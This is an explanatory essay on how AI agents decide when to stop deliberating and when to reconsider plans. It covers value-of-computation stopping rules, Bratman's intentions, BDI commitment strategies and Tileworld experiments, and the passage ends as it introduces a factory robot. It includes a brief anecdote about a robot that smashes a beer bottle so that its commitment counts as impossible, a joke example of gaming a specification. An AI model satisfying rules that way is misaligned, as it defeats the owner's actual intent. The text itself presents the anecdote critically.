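| Opponent's search depth | Wins for MGSS2 | Wins for alpha-beta | Positions examined by MGSS2 | Positions examined by alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 moves | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
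| 6 moves | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

A score of 6–2 is weak evidence that MGSS2 was the better player, since a player facing an equal opponent would do at least that well about 14% of the time. MGSS2's smaller search is more impressive, since alpha-beta at depth 6 examined about 61 times as many positions.

These figures don't include the time MGSS2 spent deciding which positions to examine. Frank makes this point about the original MGSS\*, whose running time also grew faster than the number of positions it examined. MGSS2 would have lost its speed advantage at depth 6 only if it took 61 times as long over each position, but at depth 2 five times as long would have been enough.

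Frank considers the one-step assumption a more fundamental problem, because it made MGSS\* stop searching once no single step could change its move. He describes a later method by Eric Baum and Warren Smith that drops the assumption and uses several mathematical shortcuts to keep the calculation manageable.

### How long the best policy can take

Hay and colleagues treat deliberation as a series of decisions in which the agent can either run another computation or stop and act. They show that under the best policy, the average number of computations is never more than

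value of perfect information / cost of one computation,

where the value of perfect information is how much the agent would gain on average if it knew everything relevant to the choice. With B worth 15 or 3, this is 2.5, so at 0.5 per computation, the average can't be more than five. An agent that follows the best policy is therefore certain to act eventually.

However, there may be no fixed limit on how many simulations an agent should run. Suppose one plan succeeds half the time, and another has a success rate of either one third or two thirds, each equally likely. A success earns 1 point, and each simulation of the second plan deducts 0.005. The agent's best policy is then to keep simulating until successes and failures differ by two, which takes 3.6 simulations on average. But a success and a failure cancel out, so the agent has a 4/9 chance of being back where it started after two simulations.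 (Hay and colleagues put this chance at 1/3, apparently by mistake.) The same can happen after the next two, and so on without limit.

The agent may even be right to keep simulating until the total cost exceeds the value of knowing the second plan's true success rate, which is about 0.083. About once in 660 decisions, the agent has run 16 simulations at a total cost of 0.08 and is back where it started. It should carry on, bringing the total to at least 0.09, because it can't recover the 0.08 and its prospects are as good as they were at the beginning, when simulating was worthwhile.

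In other cases, there is a maximum. If the second plan's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the first plan's is known to be λ, the best policy never runs more than

λ(1 − λ)/*c* − 3

simulations, where *c* is the cost of each one. For λ = 0.5 and *c* = 0.005, this is 47. The difference is that each new simulation now changes the agent's estimate less than the one before, so eventually no further simulation is worth its cost.

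Working out the best policy can itself take a lot of computation. In this example, the time it takes grows with 1/*c*², where *c* is the penalty for each simulation, so reducing the penalty to a tenth makes the policy take up to a hundred times as long to compute. Hay and colleagues recommend this calculation when each computation takes substantial time or resources, or when the decision is critical. For a program that runs thousands of quick simulations, they use a rougher estimate of each simulation's value.

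They tested the rougher method on Go, using Pachi, a strong program that evaluates moves by simulating games with partly random play. Pachi chose which move to simulate next using UCT, a method from research on gambling machines. A gambler loses money on a bad machine and so learns to avoid it, but simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Such methods also have no built-in stopping point, because they are designed for gambling that goes on forever.

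Hay and colleagues changed how the program chose simulations for its own next move, and made it stop when the best remaining simulation had an estimated value of less than 0.000001. It could then use the saved simulations for later moves. Pachi could also save simulations, but kept its own rule of thumb for stopping. In games on a small 9 × 9 board, with 10,000 simulations per move, the new version won 64% of the time. They played 1,000 games at each setting, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result. But the new version also chose its simulations differently, so the result doesn't measure the effect of the stopping rule alone.

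The advantage was greatest with an intermediate number of simulations per move. With too few, stopping early led to poor moves, and with plenty, the simulations the program saved were of little use later.

### Where the estimates come from

To use a stopping rule based on the value of computation, an agent needs to know how much a computation is likely to change its estimates. The agent can't find this out by running the computation, so the designer has to supply the information or give the agent a way to learn it. For MGSS2, Russell used statistics from Othello on how the value of the best reply tends to vary. For Go, Hay and colleagues found their threshold of 0.000001 by trying different values against UCT.

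For their robot in an office building, Dean and colleagues generated 380,000 data points on how much its policy improved when the planner considered more states. To predict the improvement, they needed to know how good the current policy seemed to be as well as how many states the planner had already considered. The planner then used these statistics to choose how many states to add in each round, picking the number that gave the most improvement for the time it took.

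Such profiles also help an agent choose between methods. In an example from Alexander and colleagues, an agent has two problems to schedule and three methods available. All three would score 90 on one problem, so the agent should use the fastest, which takes 10 units of time. On the other problem, the first method scores 20 in 7 units, the second 60 in 10, and the third 90 in 18. An agent with 20 units in total should settle for 60 on this problem, and one with 28 can get 90.

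Collecting enough data for a profile can take a long time. Alexander and colleagues suggest starting with a small sample and updating the profile as the agent works, but warn that the agent may control its thinking very badly at first. Wefald and Russell (1989), in *Adaptive Learning of Decision-Theoretic Search Control Knowledge*, also studied how a program can learn what it needs to know to control its search.

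If the agent underestimates the value of further thought, it acts too soon. Suppose B is worth 15 or 3, but the agent's statistics come from an easier problem and put B between 8.5 and 9.5. The agent calculates that B can't be better than A, so it takes A immediately and misses an average gain of 2.

An agent can fall into the Hamlet syndrome if it overestimates the value of further thought. Suppose it has found out what B is worth, but still estimates from its statistics that another check would gain 0.8. The check uses up only 0.5, so the agent runs it and learns nothing. If it doesn't correct its statistics, it will keep running checks for the same reason. After ten checks it has lost 5, and nothing in the rule will make it stop.

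The agent in this example can lose at most 2 on average by acting too soon, but there is no limit to what it can lose by continuing to think. It therefore makes sense for the designer to add a fixed time limit, even if the agent normally stops by itself. Token budgets serve a similar purpose by limiting how much text a language model can generate while reasoning.

An agent that learns from experience will also find it easier to correct its estimate of how useful further thought is when that estimate is too high than when it is too low. If it runs ten useless checks, it has ten pieces of evidence that checking is less useful than it thought. But if it acts too soon, it never finds out what the next computation would have shown, so it may keep making the same mistake. The designer could make it think for longer than seems worthwhile in, say, one decision in twenty and record whether its choice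 changes. This would waste a little time on most of those decisions, but the agent would learn when it had been stopping too early.

The agent can also misjudge how much it loses by taking time to think. Many models, including the main one in *Selecting Computations*, subtract the same amount for every computation. That is reasonable for a robot holding up a conveyor belt, but not for one that has to get its battery away from a bomb. If each minute of thought seems to gain 2 points and lose 1, the robot will keep thinking until it is too late to save the battery. Hay and colleagues note that the model can allow for a deadline by including the time in its description of the agent's situation. The robot would then lose the battery's full value in the first minute that left too little time to pull the wagon out, so it would stop thinking before that.

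## How does commitment to a plan limit deliberation?

A stopping rule ends one round of deliberation, but the agent may immediately start another. Suppose Alfred, the household robot, spends two minutes deciding to wash the plates before it vacuums the floor. If it reconsiders this order after every plate, thirty plates will take an extra hour, even if it stops deliberating at a sensible point each time. Alfred could save that hour by treating the decision as settled.

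Its plan to wash the plates first would then be an intention. The philosopher Michael Bratman developed a theory of intentions in the 1980s, and AI researchers used it as the basis for a family of designs called belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents.

### What a settled plan does

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1992) gives two reasons to form intentions about the future instead of deciding what to do when the time comes. First, deliberation takes time, and an agent may have little of it when it has to act, so it helps to have done the thinking earlier. Second, people need to coordinate their own activities and coordinate with each other. For example, Bratman's spouse can arrange to meet his plane only if he has settled on a flight.

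In his example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. That intention raises a narrower question, which is how to get from his hotel to the airport. The afternoon limousine conflicts with his plan to meet an old friend, so he rules it out without weighing its merits. He can still take a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he only has to compare those two for speed, convenience and price.

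Plans limit deliberation because they must meet two requirements. They must be consistent, meaning that the agent could carry them all out together if its beliefs are true. They must also have what Bratman calls means-end coherence, meaning that the agent can leave the details of a plan open at first but must fill them in in time to carry it out. In an example from *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988), someone who plans to spend all her cash at lunch can't also plan to buy a book with cash. But she can plan to buy the book and decide later how to pay, because she could use a credit card.

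An agent can save a lot of work by settling one decision at a time. Suppose a robot has four hours to fill and ten possible tasks for each, which makes 10⁴ = 10,000 possible schedules. If it settles the first hour, then chooses a task for the second that fits with the first, and so on, it considers at most 40 options. It may miss the best schedule, and it saves nothing if it keeps going back to the first hour. Bratman therefore holds that an agent should, by default, keep an intention without reconsidering it.

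### The filter and the override

Bratman and his co-authors turned this theory into a design for an artificial agent, later known as IRMA. Planning programs of the time worked out how to reach a goal but assumed that the world stood still while they did so. Decision theory compared options but took the list of options as given. The 1988 design combines planning with comparing, and uses the agent's existing plans to limit how much of either it does:

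1. One component, the means-end reasoner, proposes ways to fill in unfinished plans. Another, the opportunity analyser, proposes options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings.
2. A compatibility filter checks each option against the agent's existing plans. Compatible options go to deliberation.
3. In parallel, an override checks the option against a set of conditions that justify interrupting a plan.
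4. If an option conflicts with a plan and meets none of these conditions, the agent drops it. If it meets one, the agent deliberates about whether to take the option or keep the plan.
5. The agent adds whatever it decides to its plans.

Suppose a robot is due to deliver a parcel to the third floor at three o'clock, and someone asks it to collect a package from the ground floor. If the collection is at four, the request passes the filter, and the robot deliberates about whether to accept it. If the collection is also at three, it conflicts with the delivery, and by default the robot rejects the request without comparing the two jobs. But if the package contains medicine and the designer has made medical requests a condition for an override, the robot compares the two jobs, and may still decide to deliver the parcel first.

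The filter can be imperfect. It could check only whether two activities overlap in time and place, which a program can often do quickly. Bratman and colleagues call a filter "leaky" if it lets through some options that conflict with the agent's plans, and "clogged" if it blocks some that don't. A leaky filter wastes some of the robot's time, but a clogged one may be worse, because the robot could lose a good option without considering it.

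### When reopening a plan pays

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the override with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a faulty video display. It assumes the picture tube has burnt out, so it brings a new one and intends to fit it. When it arrives, it may discover another option.

| What Rosie finds | Override triggered? | Reconsidering worthwhile? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
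| Someone has turned off the contrast | Yes | Yes | Rosie turns it up and saves a tube |
| The old tube is repairable, which is slightly better than replacing it | Yes | No | Rosie loses more by deliberating than it gains from the repair |
| There is a slightly better spare tube, and comparing the two is easy | No | Yes | Rosie fits the worse tube |
| There is a slightly better spare tube, but comparing the two would hold up important work | No | No | Rosie fits the tube it brought and moves on |

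Suppose deliberating loses Rosie 2 points. If turning up the contrast is 20 points better than its plan to replace the tube, Rosie gains 18 points by reconsidering. If the better option is repairing the tube, and it is only 1 point better, Rosie loses 1 point overall. If Rosie deliberates and keeps its original plan, for example because the old tube would soon fail again, it loses the full 2 points.

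The lecture slides *Practical Reasoning Agents* use a simpler test, under which reconsideration is correct whenever it changes the agent's intentions. By that test, Rosie was right to deliberate about repairing the tube. The 1988 test is better because it takes into account the time Rosie lost.

Bratman and colleagues call Rosie "cautious" when a conflicting option triggers the override and "bold" when it doesn't. The same robot can therefore be bold about spare tubes and cautious about repairs. (Researchers who test bold and cautious agents usually apply the words to an agent's whole policy.)

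No override will be right every time. To trigger only when reconsidering would help, it would have to predict what Rosie would decide. Rosie could then take the new option whenever the override triggered, without deliberating.

The designer can't eliminate both wasted deliberation and missed opportunities, and has to choose which to risk. If tubes are very expensive, Rosie should reconsider whenever there is an alternative to replacing one, although this will sometimes waste time. Rosie should ignore spares if the available tubes are nearly identical, although it will occasionally miss a better one. Bratman and colleagues suggest that the agent might eventually adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities. Missed opportunities would be harder to count, since Rosie may never learn that the spare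 tube was better.

### What makes an agent drop an intention

An agent also needs to know when to give up an intention even if no new option has come along. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, define three commitment strategies:

- A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it.
- A single-minded agent also drops an intention when it no longer believes it can achieve it.
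- An open-minded agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it or no longer has it as a goal. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent can only have goals that it believes are possible, so an open-minded agent drops impossible intentions too.

*Practical Reasoning Agents* has a story about a household robot called Willie that shows why the differences matter. Willie's owner asks for a beer, finds out which brand it is and says "Never mind". Willie brings the beer anyway. The strategies would lead to different behaviour in this and other situations:

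| Strategy | Willie has delivered the beer | There is no beer left | The owner says "Never mind" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Drops the intention | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Single-minded | Drops it | Drops it | Keeps it |
| Open-minded | Drops it | Drops it | Drops it, if pleasing the owner was the point |

Later in the story, the manufacturer modifies Willie, and the owner asks for the last beer in the house. Willie fetches it, smashes the bottle and leaves. Willie explains that its specifications required it to drop a commitment once it was fulfilled or impossible, and that breaking the bottle made this one impossible. A commitment strategy only determines when an intention ends, so the designer also has to make sure that the agent's actions serve the intention until then.

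Rao and Georgeff add an axiom of "no infinite deferral", which states that an agent eventually gives up every intention. A blindly committed agent gives one up only when it believes it has succeeded, so the axiom implies that it will eventually believe this. That doesn't rule out the Hamlet syndrome because, as Rao and Georgeff point out, the proof doesn't depend on whether the agent ever acts on its intentions. The agent may also be wrong about having succeeded. The axiom describes an agent that doesn't put things off forever, but a programmer still has to find a way to build one.

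In a program, the tests for dropping an intention go inside the planning loop. The simplest loop carries out a whole plan before checking anything. In the most developed version in *Practical Reasoning Agents*, the agent does the following after each action:

1. It observes the world and updates its beliefs.
2. It runs a quick test of whether to reconsider its intentions. Only if the answer is yes does it list its options and choose again.
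3. If its plan no longer suits its intentions and beliefs, it makes a new plan.
4. If it has finished the plan, achieved the goal or come to believe that the goal is impossible, it leaves this inner loop and chooses a new goal. Otherwise, it takes the next action.

The last step makes the agent single-minded. To make it open-minded, the programmer would add a check that the agent still has the goal. An override like Rosie's would go in the second step, just before the agent chooses again, which takes a lot of computation.

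An air-traffic system called OASIS used single-minded commitment. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, report that it was being tested at Sydney airport with live radar data. One part of the system worked out the best landing order and times, then kept to that schedule until all the aircraft had landed in that order or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. If the wind changed but every aircraft could still meet its landing time, the system kept the same schedule, whereas classical decision theory would have required it to recalculate the whole sequence.

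A designer can also combine strategies. For example, an agent could be open-minded about its goals and single-minded about how to achieve them. A delivery robot of this kind would abandon a delivery if the customer cancelled it, but would not look for a better route while its current one remained possible.

### Keeping the override cheap

The override has to take much less time than the deliberation it is meant to prevent. Suppose a robot meets 100 options that conflict with its plans, and deliberating about each would take 10 seconds, or 1,000 seconds in total. If the override takes 0.1 seconds per option and lets five through, the robot spends 10 seconds on checks and 50 on deliberation. If the override takes 9 seconds per option, the total is 950 seconds, a saving of only 50, and at 10 seconds per option the total is 1,050 seconds, which is longer than deliberating about every option.

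Bratman and colleagues left open how the override should work. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani compares several proposals, mostly using Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by filling holes while new ones appear. In an early version by Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette, the override triggers when another hole's value exceeds that of the agent's current target by more than a set number of points. This is quick to check, but it only suits tasks where points are what matters.

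A more general override could compare how desirable the two options are overall. But Cariani objects that deliberation is plausibly that same comparison, so the override would take almost as long as the deliberation it was supposed to prevent.

Other researchers treat the decision to reconsider as metareasoning, with the agent estimating whether deliberation would be worthwhile. Cariani examines a model by Martijn Schut and colleagues, which compares the distance to the agent's target with

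average distance to a location on the grid / estimated number of new holes.

The agent keeps its intention if the average distance divided by the number of new holes is larger than the agent's distance from its target. Suppose the agent is 3 steps from its target and the average distance is 8. With two new holes, the result is 4, so the agent carries on. With four, it is 2, so the agent deliberates again.

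Cariani doubts that these figures are good estimates, because they leave out how much the holes are worth and how close the new ones are. His main objection is that this is just a simple test of the agent's surroundings, so calling it metareasoning explains little. The word applies in a broad sense that covers any process that controls thinking. But metareasoning in that sense doesn't have to resemble deliberation, so the agent doesn't need to estimate the value of deliberating.

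This is a fair criticism of Schut's formula. It is less convincing against methods like Russell and Wefald's, which use statistics to estimate how likely a computation is to change the agent's choice. Those estimates are about the agent's own reasoning, though they would also have to be quick.

Cariani's alternative is to look at the "determinants" of the agent's preferences, which are the separate factors that make an option more or less desirable. In Tileworld, they include a hole's value and its distance. The override uses only the determinants that the agent knows at little or no cost, and doesn't combine them. It triggers if, for at least one known determinant *dᵢ*,

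*dᵢ*(new option) − *dᵢ*(current intention) > τ*ᵢ*,

where τ*ᵢ* is the threshold for that determinant.

Suppose the agent is heading for a 5-point hole 6 steps away, and it reconsiders if a new hole is worth over 3 points more or is over 4 steps closer. A 9-point hole appears 12 steps away. It is worth 4 points more, which triggers the override, so the agent deliberates about whether the extra points justify the longer walk.

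The override compares a new option only with the agent's existing intention on the same question, such as which hole to fill. It wouldn't compare a new hole with a plan to recharge at noon. If the agent hasn't yet settled the question, the option waits for ordinary deliberation. The override also uses only information the agent has without extra work. If the agent can see a hole's value only from nearby, for example, that value can't trigger the override when the agent is across the grid.

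An agent's preferences may be too complex to separate into factors. Cariani suggests that such an agent could use a rough model of its preferences for the override and the full preferences for deliberation. He takes this idea from explainable AI, where one program can give an approximate account of what influenced another's output.

Checking the factors separately is quick, but it can miss good options. For example, a new hole worth 7 points and 4 steps away would offer about twice as many points per step as the current target, but it wouldn't trigger the override because it is only 2 points more valuable and 2 steps closer. Cariani discusses a similar case where an agent needs a certain total score and a small nearby hole would complete it. He would add progress towards the total as another determinant. The designer could add points per step in the same way, but with enough additions the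 override would become the full comparison that Cariani wanted to avoid. How well his version balances speed against missed options is unknown, since he works through only a simple example and calls for simulations.

### Is it irrational to keep an old plan?

It may seem irrational for an agent to carry on with an old plan if it would choose differently now. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an "interim report", a judgement based on what the agent currently knows and believes. If that judgement turns out to be wrong, he saw no general reason to act on the intention.

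Bratman replies that this overlooks what it takes to reconsider. Suppose someone decides to go to the theatre and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than she expected. With some thought, she might prefer a concert. But thinking takes time, and she may have arranged the rest of her evening around the play. She does better to see the play unless the concert is enough of an improvement to make up for the lost time and the disruption to her evening.

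She also can't stop each time to work out whether reconsidering is worthwhile. Bratman says that anyone who did this regularly would get "hopelessly tangled up", and that people mostly rely on habit. He therefore considers it reasonable to follow a habit that serves the person's rational desires well enough in the long run, even on an occasion when reconsidering would have been better. Thorstad, who judges a choice separately from the procedure behind it, could approve of the habit and still call the resulting choice a mistake.

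A habit of keeping to plans also has benefits besides saving time. People are more willing to arrange lunch with someone who reliably turns up. Someone starting a book can more easily justify the early sacrifices if she knows she won't abandon it at the first excuse.

Bratman then considers a harder objection, based on J. J. C. Smart's criticism of rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules that have the best consequences. Suppose such a rule tells us to keep promises, but breaking a promise made to a dying person on a desert island would do more good. Smart thought that keeping the promise would be "rule-worship", since only its consequences justified the rule. Similarly, if a habit is justified only by its results, it seems irrational to follow it when doing so clearly leads to a worse result.

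Bratman answers by limiting the habit to cases where it isn't obvious to the person that reconsidering would be worthwhile. When it is obvious, she has to reconsider, unless she has a special reason to distrust her own judgement. If Rosie were a person, she would have no excuse for replacing the tube after noticing that the contrast was off.

This limit matters in a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill but won't kill you. The billionaire pays in the morning, so by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink. If you know that at midnight, it is hard to see how you could intend to drink. Edward McClennen argues that you should adopt a policy of carrying out such intentions and then drink the toxin, because people with that policy get the money. Bratman disagrees,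 because in the afternoon you would obviously do better not to drink.

However, he conjectures that McClennen's approach may be right for designing machines. A designer can choose whichever policy gives the best results in the long run, without having to follow it, and build it into a machine that doesn't have to justify it. The designer can do this even if the policy sometimes makes the machine keep an obviously worse plan. The policy might still make the machine reconsider in obvious cases, but only if doing so improved its results overall.

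This answer suits a simple robot better than one that can assess its own policies. Smart's objection applies to what Bratman calls reflective agents, which seek justification for both their rules and their individual acts. A robot that could judge both might see that its policy was good but that following it now would be a mistake.

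## How often should an agent reconsider its plan?

A designer who wants a robot to keep to its plans still has to decide how often it should reconsider them. Suppose that at each step there is a 10% chance that reconsidering would change the robot's plan, and that each missed change wastes 5 steps. A robot that never reconsiders then wastes an average of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 steps for every step it takes. Reconsidering at every step is better only if it takes less time than half a step. If the world starts changing faster and the chance rises to 40%, that limit rises to two steps.

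How often an agent reconsiders its plan should depend on how fast the world changes and how long reconsidering takes. Researchers have tested this by comparing bold agents, which finish each plan before they reconsider, with cautious agents, which reconsider before every action.

### Tileworld

Most of these tests use Tileworld, the simulated grid from Pollack and Ringuette's *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). In the original version, the agent has to avoid obstacles while pushing tiles into holes to fill them. As the agent works, objects appear and disappear at rates the experimenter sets.

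The grid suits the question because a plan made on it can go out of date. The hole the agent is heading for may vanish, or a better one may appear. Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, says the grid is intentionally artificial so that researchers can study one feature of an environment at a time. In a real warehouse, a busier day brings more obstacles and more jobs as well as faster change, so it would be hard to tell which had made the robot perform worse.

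Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared bold and cautious agents in a simplified Tileworld under various conditions. Pollack credits them with showing that commitment to existing goals is a workable strategy.

In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge (2001) ran a later version of the comparison. Their grid is 20 by 20 squares and has no tiles. The agent scores 10 points for reaching a hole and can move one square in any direction, including diagonally. When it deliberates, it always chooses the closest hole. A new hole appears every 60 to 240 ticks of the world's clock and lasts 240 to 960 ticks.

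They varied the planning cost (the number of time-steps the agent takes to form a plan) and the "dynamism" (how fast the world runs compared with the agent). If we read dynamism as the number of world ticks per move, the averages work out as follows.

| Dynamism | Moves between new holes | Moves before a hole vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 600 |
| 10 | 15 | 60 |
| 28 | 5.4 | 21 |
| 80 | 1.9 | 7.5 |

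An agent's effectiveness was its score divided by the highest score it could have achieved. An agent that filled 30 holes when it could have filled 50 would get 0.6. Each run lasted 15,000 time-steps, with 25 runs at each setting.

### Where bold and cautious agents change places

When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slow worlds, but the cautious agent overtook it once dynamism passed about 28. At that speed, a new hole appears about every five moves, while the average distance between two random squares is about nine. The agent is probably starting to fall behind, so its choice of holes matters more. A bold agent also walks all the way to holes that have already vanished, more often as holes become short-lived.

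Schut and Wooldridge say the result fits the intuition that an agent should stick to its plan when the world is unlikely to change. But this intuition doesn't explain why the cautious agent did worse in slow worlds. If replanning takes no time, it should do no harm, even when it is unnecessary. Perhaps choosing a hole used up time that the planning cost didn't cover, or perhaps switching to the closest hole makes for a longer walk overall. They don't explain the difference, and they give no significance test for the point where the curves cross.

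Slow planning hurts a cautious agent much more than a bold one. Suppose a hole is nine moves away and each plan takes four time-steps. A bold agent plans once and arrives after 4 + 9 = 13 time-steps, while a cautious agent plans before every move and takes 9 × (4 + 1) = 45. At a dynamism of 28, the hole would normally have vanished by then. In the experiments, the cautious agent did suffer the most when each plan took four time-steps.

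### A test with more to think about

The original Tileworld gave an agent little to deliberate about. The agent had only one kind of goal and earned the same score however it filled a given hole. Pollack therefore added a fuel supply, a petrol station and a second kind of goal, building stockpiles of tiles in particular places. In the new version, tiles and holes also had shapes, and the agent earned more for matching them. It could carry several tiles at once, but doing so used fuel faster.

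She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs for each combination, or 7,854 runs in all. Each run lasted 80,000 ticks, where a tick is the time the agent takes to move one square. The least committed agent stopped to consider every change it noticed, while the most committed seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan.

More committed agents generally did better, but at the high end extra commitment brought no further improvement, and at the low end reducing it did no further harm. The table gives *t*, the gap in average effectiveness between the most and least committed agents divided by the gap's standard error. Values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

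| Rate of change | *t* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 7.0 |
| 40 | 3.2 |
| 60 | 0.7 |

The gap also grew and then shrank, and Pollack attributes this to two opposing effects. In a slow world, few new options come up and the agent has time to consider them all, so ignoring some saves little. As the world speeds up, ignoring options saves more valuable time. But the agent also completes a smaller share of its possible tasks, so it loses more by ignoring a good one.

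In the slowest and fastest worlds, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. In the slowest, scores varied a lot from run to run because the agent could sometimes complete every task. In the fastest, both agents failed at nearly everything.

Pollack never found that the least committed agent did better on average, even at the highest rate of change, whereas Schut and Wooldridge's cautious agent did better once the rate reached about 28. Their scales may not match exactly, but two other differences are likelier explanations. Considering an option takes time in Pollack's experiments, while the crossover at 28 comes from runs where planning takes no time. Pollack's committed agents can also override their commitment when an option looks important enough, but Schut and Wooldridge's bold agent can't respond to anything until it finishes its plan. A designer who can use only one policy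 might therefore do well with strong commitment and a few exceptions.

### When was reconsidering the right choice?

An average score doesn't tell us whether the agent was right to reconsider on a particular occasion. Wooldridge and Parsons (1998), in *Intention Reconsideration Reconsidered*, define what it would take for an agent to be right every time. Their model, as Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues restate it in *Intention reconsideration in theory and practice*, describes the agent's internal state as a pair (*b*, *i*), where *b* is its beliefs and *i* its intentions. Four functions produce its behaviour:

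- *N* updates the beliefs from the state of the environment.
- *M* takes the pair (*b*, *i*) and returns either "deliberate" or "act".
- *D* deliberates, which means that it computes a new set of intentions from (*b*, *i*).
- *A* selects an action from (*b*, *i*).

The agent can change its intentions only by running *D*, and *M* decides when it does so. Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues (1999), in *Robots with the Best of Intentions*, summarize the condition for an optimal agent in words. In symbols, it amounts to

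*M*(*b*, *i*) = "deliberate" exactly when *D*(*b*, *i*) ≠ *i*.

An agent can go wrong by deliberating without changing its intentions, or by acting when deliberation would have changed them. Payne (2017), in *Beliefs, Desires and Intentions*, lists these two cases alongside the two in which the agent chooses correctly.

In this model, a bold agent's *M* returns "act" until the plan is finished, and a cautious agent's *M* returns "deliberate" before every action. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and deliberation would change its intentions at 10 of them. The bold agent is wrong 10 times and the cautious agent 90 times. If deliberation would change them at 60 steps, the bold agent is wrong 60 times and the cautious agent 40. So the model also predicts that cautious agents do better than bold ones once the world changes fast enough.

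In the model, however, the crossing falls at 50 steps in 100 because every error counts equally. With the figures at the start of this section, a missed change wastes 5 steps. A robot that can reconsider in a tenth of a step's time should then do so at every step if there is even a 2% chance that it will change its mind. The model is better suited to classifying errors than to setting a policy, and an agent can't apply the condition with certainty without running *D*.

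Wooldridge and Parsons extend the model to higher levels, where another function controls *M*. Parsons and colleagues suggest that such a "tower of meta-controllers" would let a robot change its policy on reconsidering if it found the policy didn't suit its surroundings.

### Deciding at run time

To choose between a bold and a cautious agent in advance, the designer has to know how fast the world will change. Schut and Wooldridge instead propose an "adaptive" agent, which decides before each action whether to reconsider its plan. They adapt Russell and Wefald's value of computation to the choice between taking the next step of the current plan and deliberating. The agent has to estimate how good its next step would be if it deliberated first. In Tileworld, it uses the rule that Cariani criticizes, which compares the distance to its current hole with the average distance to a square divided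 by the expected number of new holes. Schut and Wooldridge give the agent a measure of how fast the world changes, but the rule doesn't use where or when holes actually appear.

When planning took no time, the adaptive agent was more effective than both the bold and the cautious agent at every speed tested. This is the clearest evidence for deciding at run time. The adaptive agent's lead over the bold agent shrank as planning took longer. When each plan took four time-steps, the two scored similarly, but the adaptive agent made far fewer moves.

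Schut and Wooldridge conclude that the adaptive agent still did better. That is true for a robot that drains its battery by moving, but their measure of effectiveness doesn't include the number of moves. If the number of moves doesn't matter, the bold agent does about as well with a simpler program.

They also measured how committed the adaptive agent was. If it carries out *k* steps of an *n*-step plan before replanning, its commitment is

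(*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1).

A cautious agent always scores 0 for commitment, and a bold one always scores 1. An agent that replans after 5 steps of a 9-step plan scores 0.5. The adaptive agent's commitment fell as the world changed faster, as we would expect. Its commitment also fell as planning took longer, so it replanned sooner.

Schut and Wooldridge explain that more holes appear when planning takes longer, so the resulting plan goes out of date sooner. That is a reason to replan earlier, but the time that replanning takes is a reason to replan later. Russell and Wefald's formula subtracts a penalty for that time, whereas Schut and Wooldridge's Tileworld rule compares only distances. Slow planning therefore affects the rule only by increasing the expected number of new holes, which always makes the agent more inclined to reconsider. A rule that included the penalty might have stayed further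 ahead of the bold agent.

The rule also overestimates how close the nearest new hole is likely to be. Suppose the agent is near the middle of the grid, where the average distance to a square is about 7, and four holes have appeared. The rule divides 7 by 4 and estimates that the nearest is less than 2 steps away, so the agent reconsiders even if its current hole is only 3 steps away. But the nearest of four randomly placed holes would be about 4 steps away on average, and there is only about a one in five chance that any of them is closer than the current hole. Dividing by the number of holes would be reasonable along a line, but on a grid the number of squares within reach grows with the square of the distance, so extra holes reduce the distance to the nearest one much more slowly.

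The rule would be hard to apply outside Tileworld. An agent that schedules deliveries, for instance, has no obvious equivalent of the average distance to a square.

### When the rate of change is wrong

The adaptive agent must know how often holes appear, and this rate must never change. Schut and Wooldridge acknowledge that these are demanding assumptions and propose that future agents could learn the rates by trial and error.

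Suppose an agent sets off for a hole 12 steps away, and the average distance to a square stays at 8. If the agent knows a new hole appears every 2 steps, it expects one new hole after 2 steps. The rule then compares 8/1 = 8 with the 10 remaining steps, and the agent reconsiders.

Now suppose that the agent wrongly believes that a new hole appears every 10 steps. After *t* steps, it expects *t*/10 new holes and has 12 − *t* steps to go, so it reconsiders only if

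12 − *t* ≥ 80/*t*, or *t*(12 − *t*) ≥ 80.

The left-hand side never exceeds 36, so the agent walks all 12 steps without reconsidering, while about six new holes appear around it. With the wrong rate, an agent designed to adapt behaves exactly like a bold one.

An agent that watched for actual changes would be less vulnerable to this. It could reconsider when its hole vanished or a closer one appeared, without having to predict how often that happens. The whole grid was visible in Schut and Wooldridge's experiments, so an agent could have detected these changes. Many real robots can't see most of their surroundings, so they would still need to estimate what might have changed out of sight.

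### Mistakes that cost more than points

A Tileworld agent that reconsiders too late misses some points but can earn others by filling the next hole, so average scores are a fair way to compare policies there. Averages can mislead when one mistake ends the task. Suppose a bold delivery robot makes 100 deliveries a day and a cautious one makes 90, but once a year the bold robot continues down a ramp that someone has just stepped onto. Any sensible owner would choose the cautious robot despite its lower average.

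The designer could still limit the robot's caution, for example by making it check for people before every movement but reconsider its route only when a delivery is finished. The Tileworld experiments vary how readily the agent reconsiders in general, so they give little guidance on which checks a robot should make constantly and which it can put off.

### A robot that fetches crisps

Parsons and colleagues thought the settings of earlier experiments were rather simple, and tried a more realistic one. Their robot, Milou, works in a food factory, where it must take potato crisps from rooms A and B to a laboratory. A planner handles navigation and updates its figures every tenth of a second. A separate deliberator runs every two seconds and chooses where Milou should go next.

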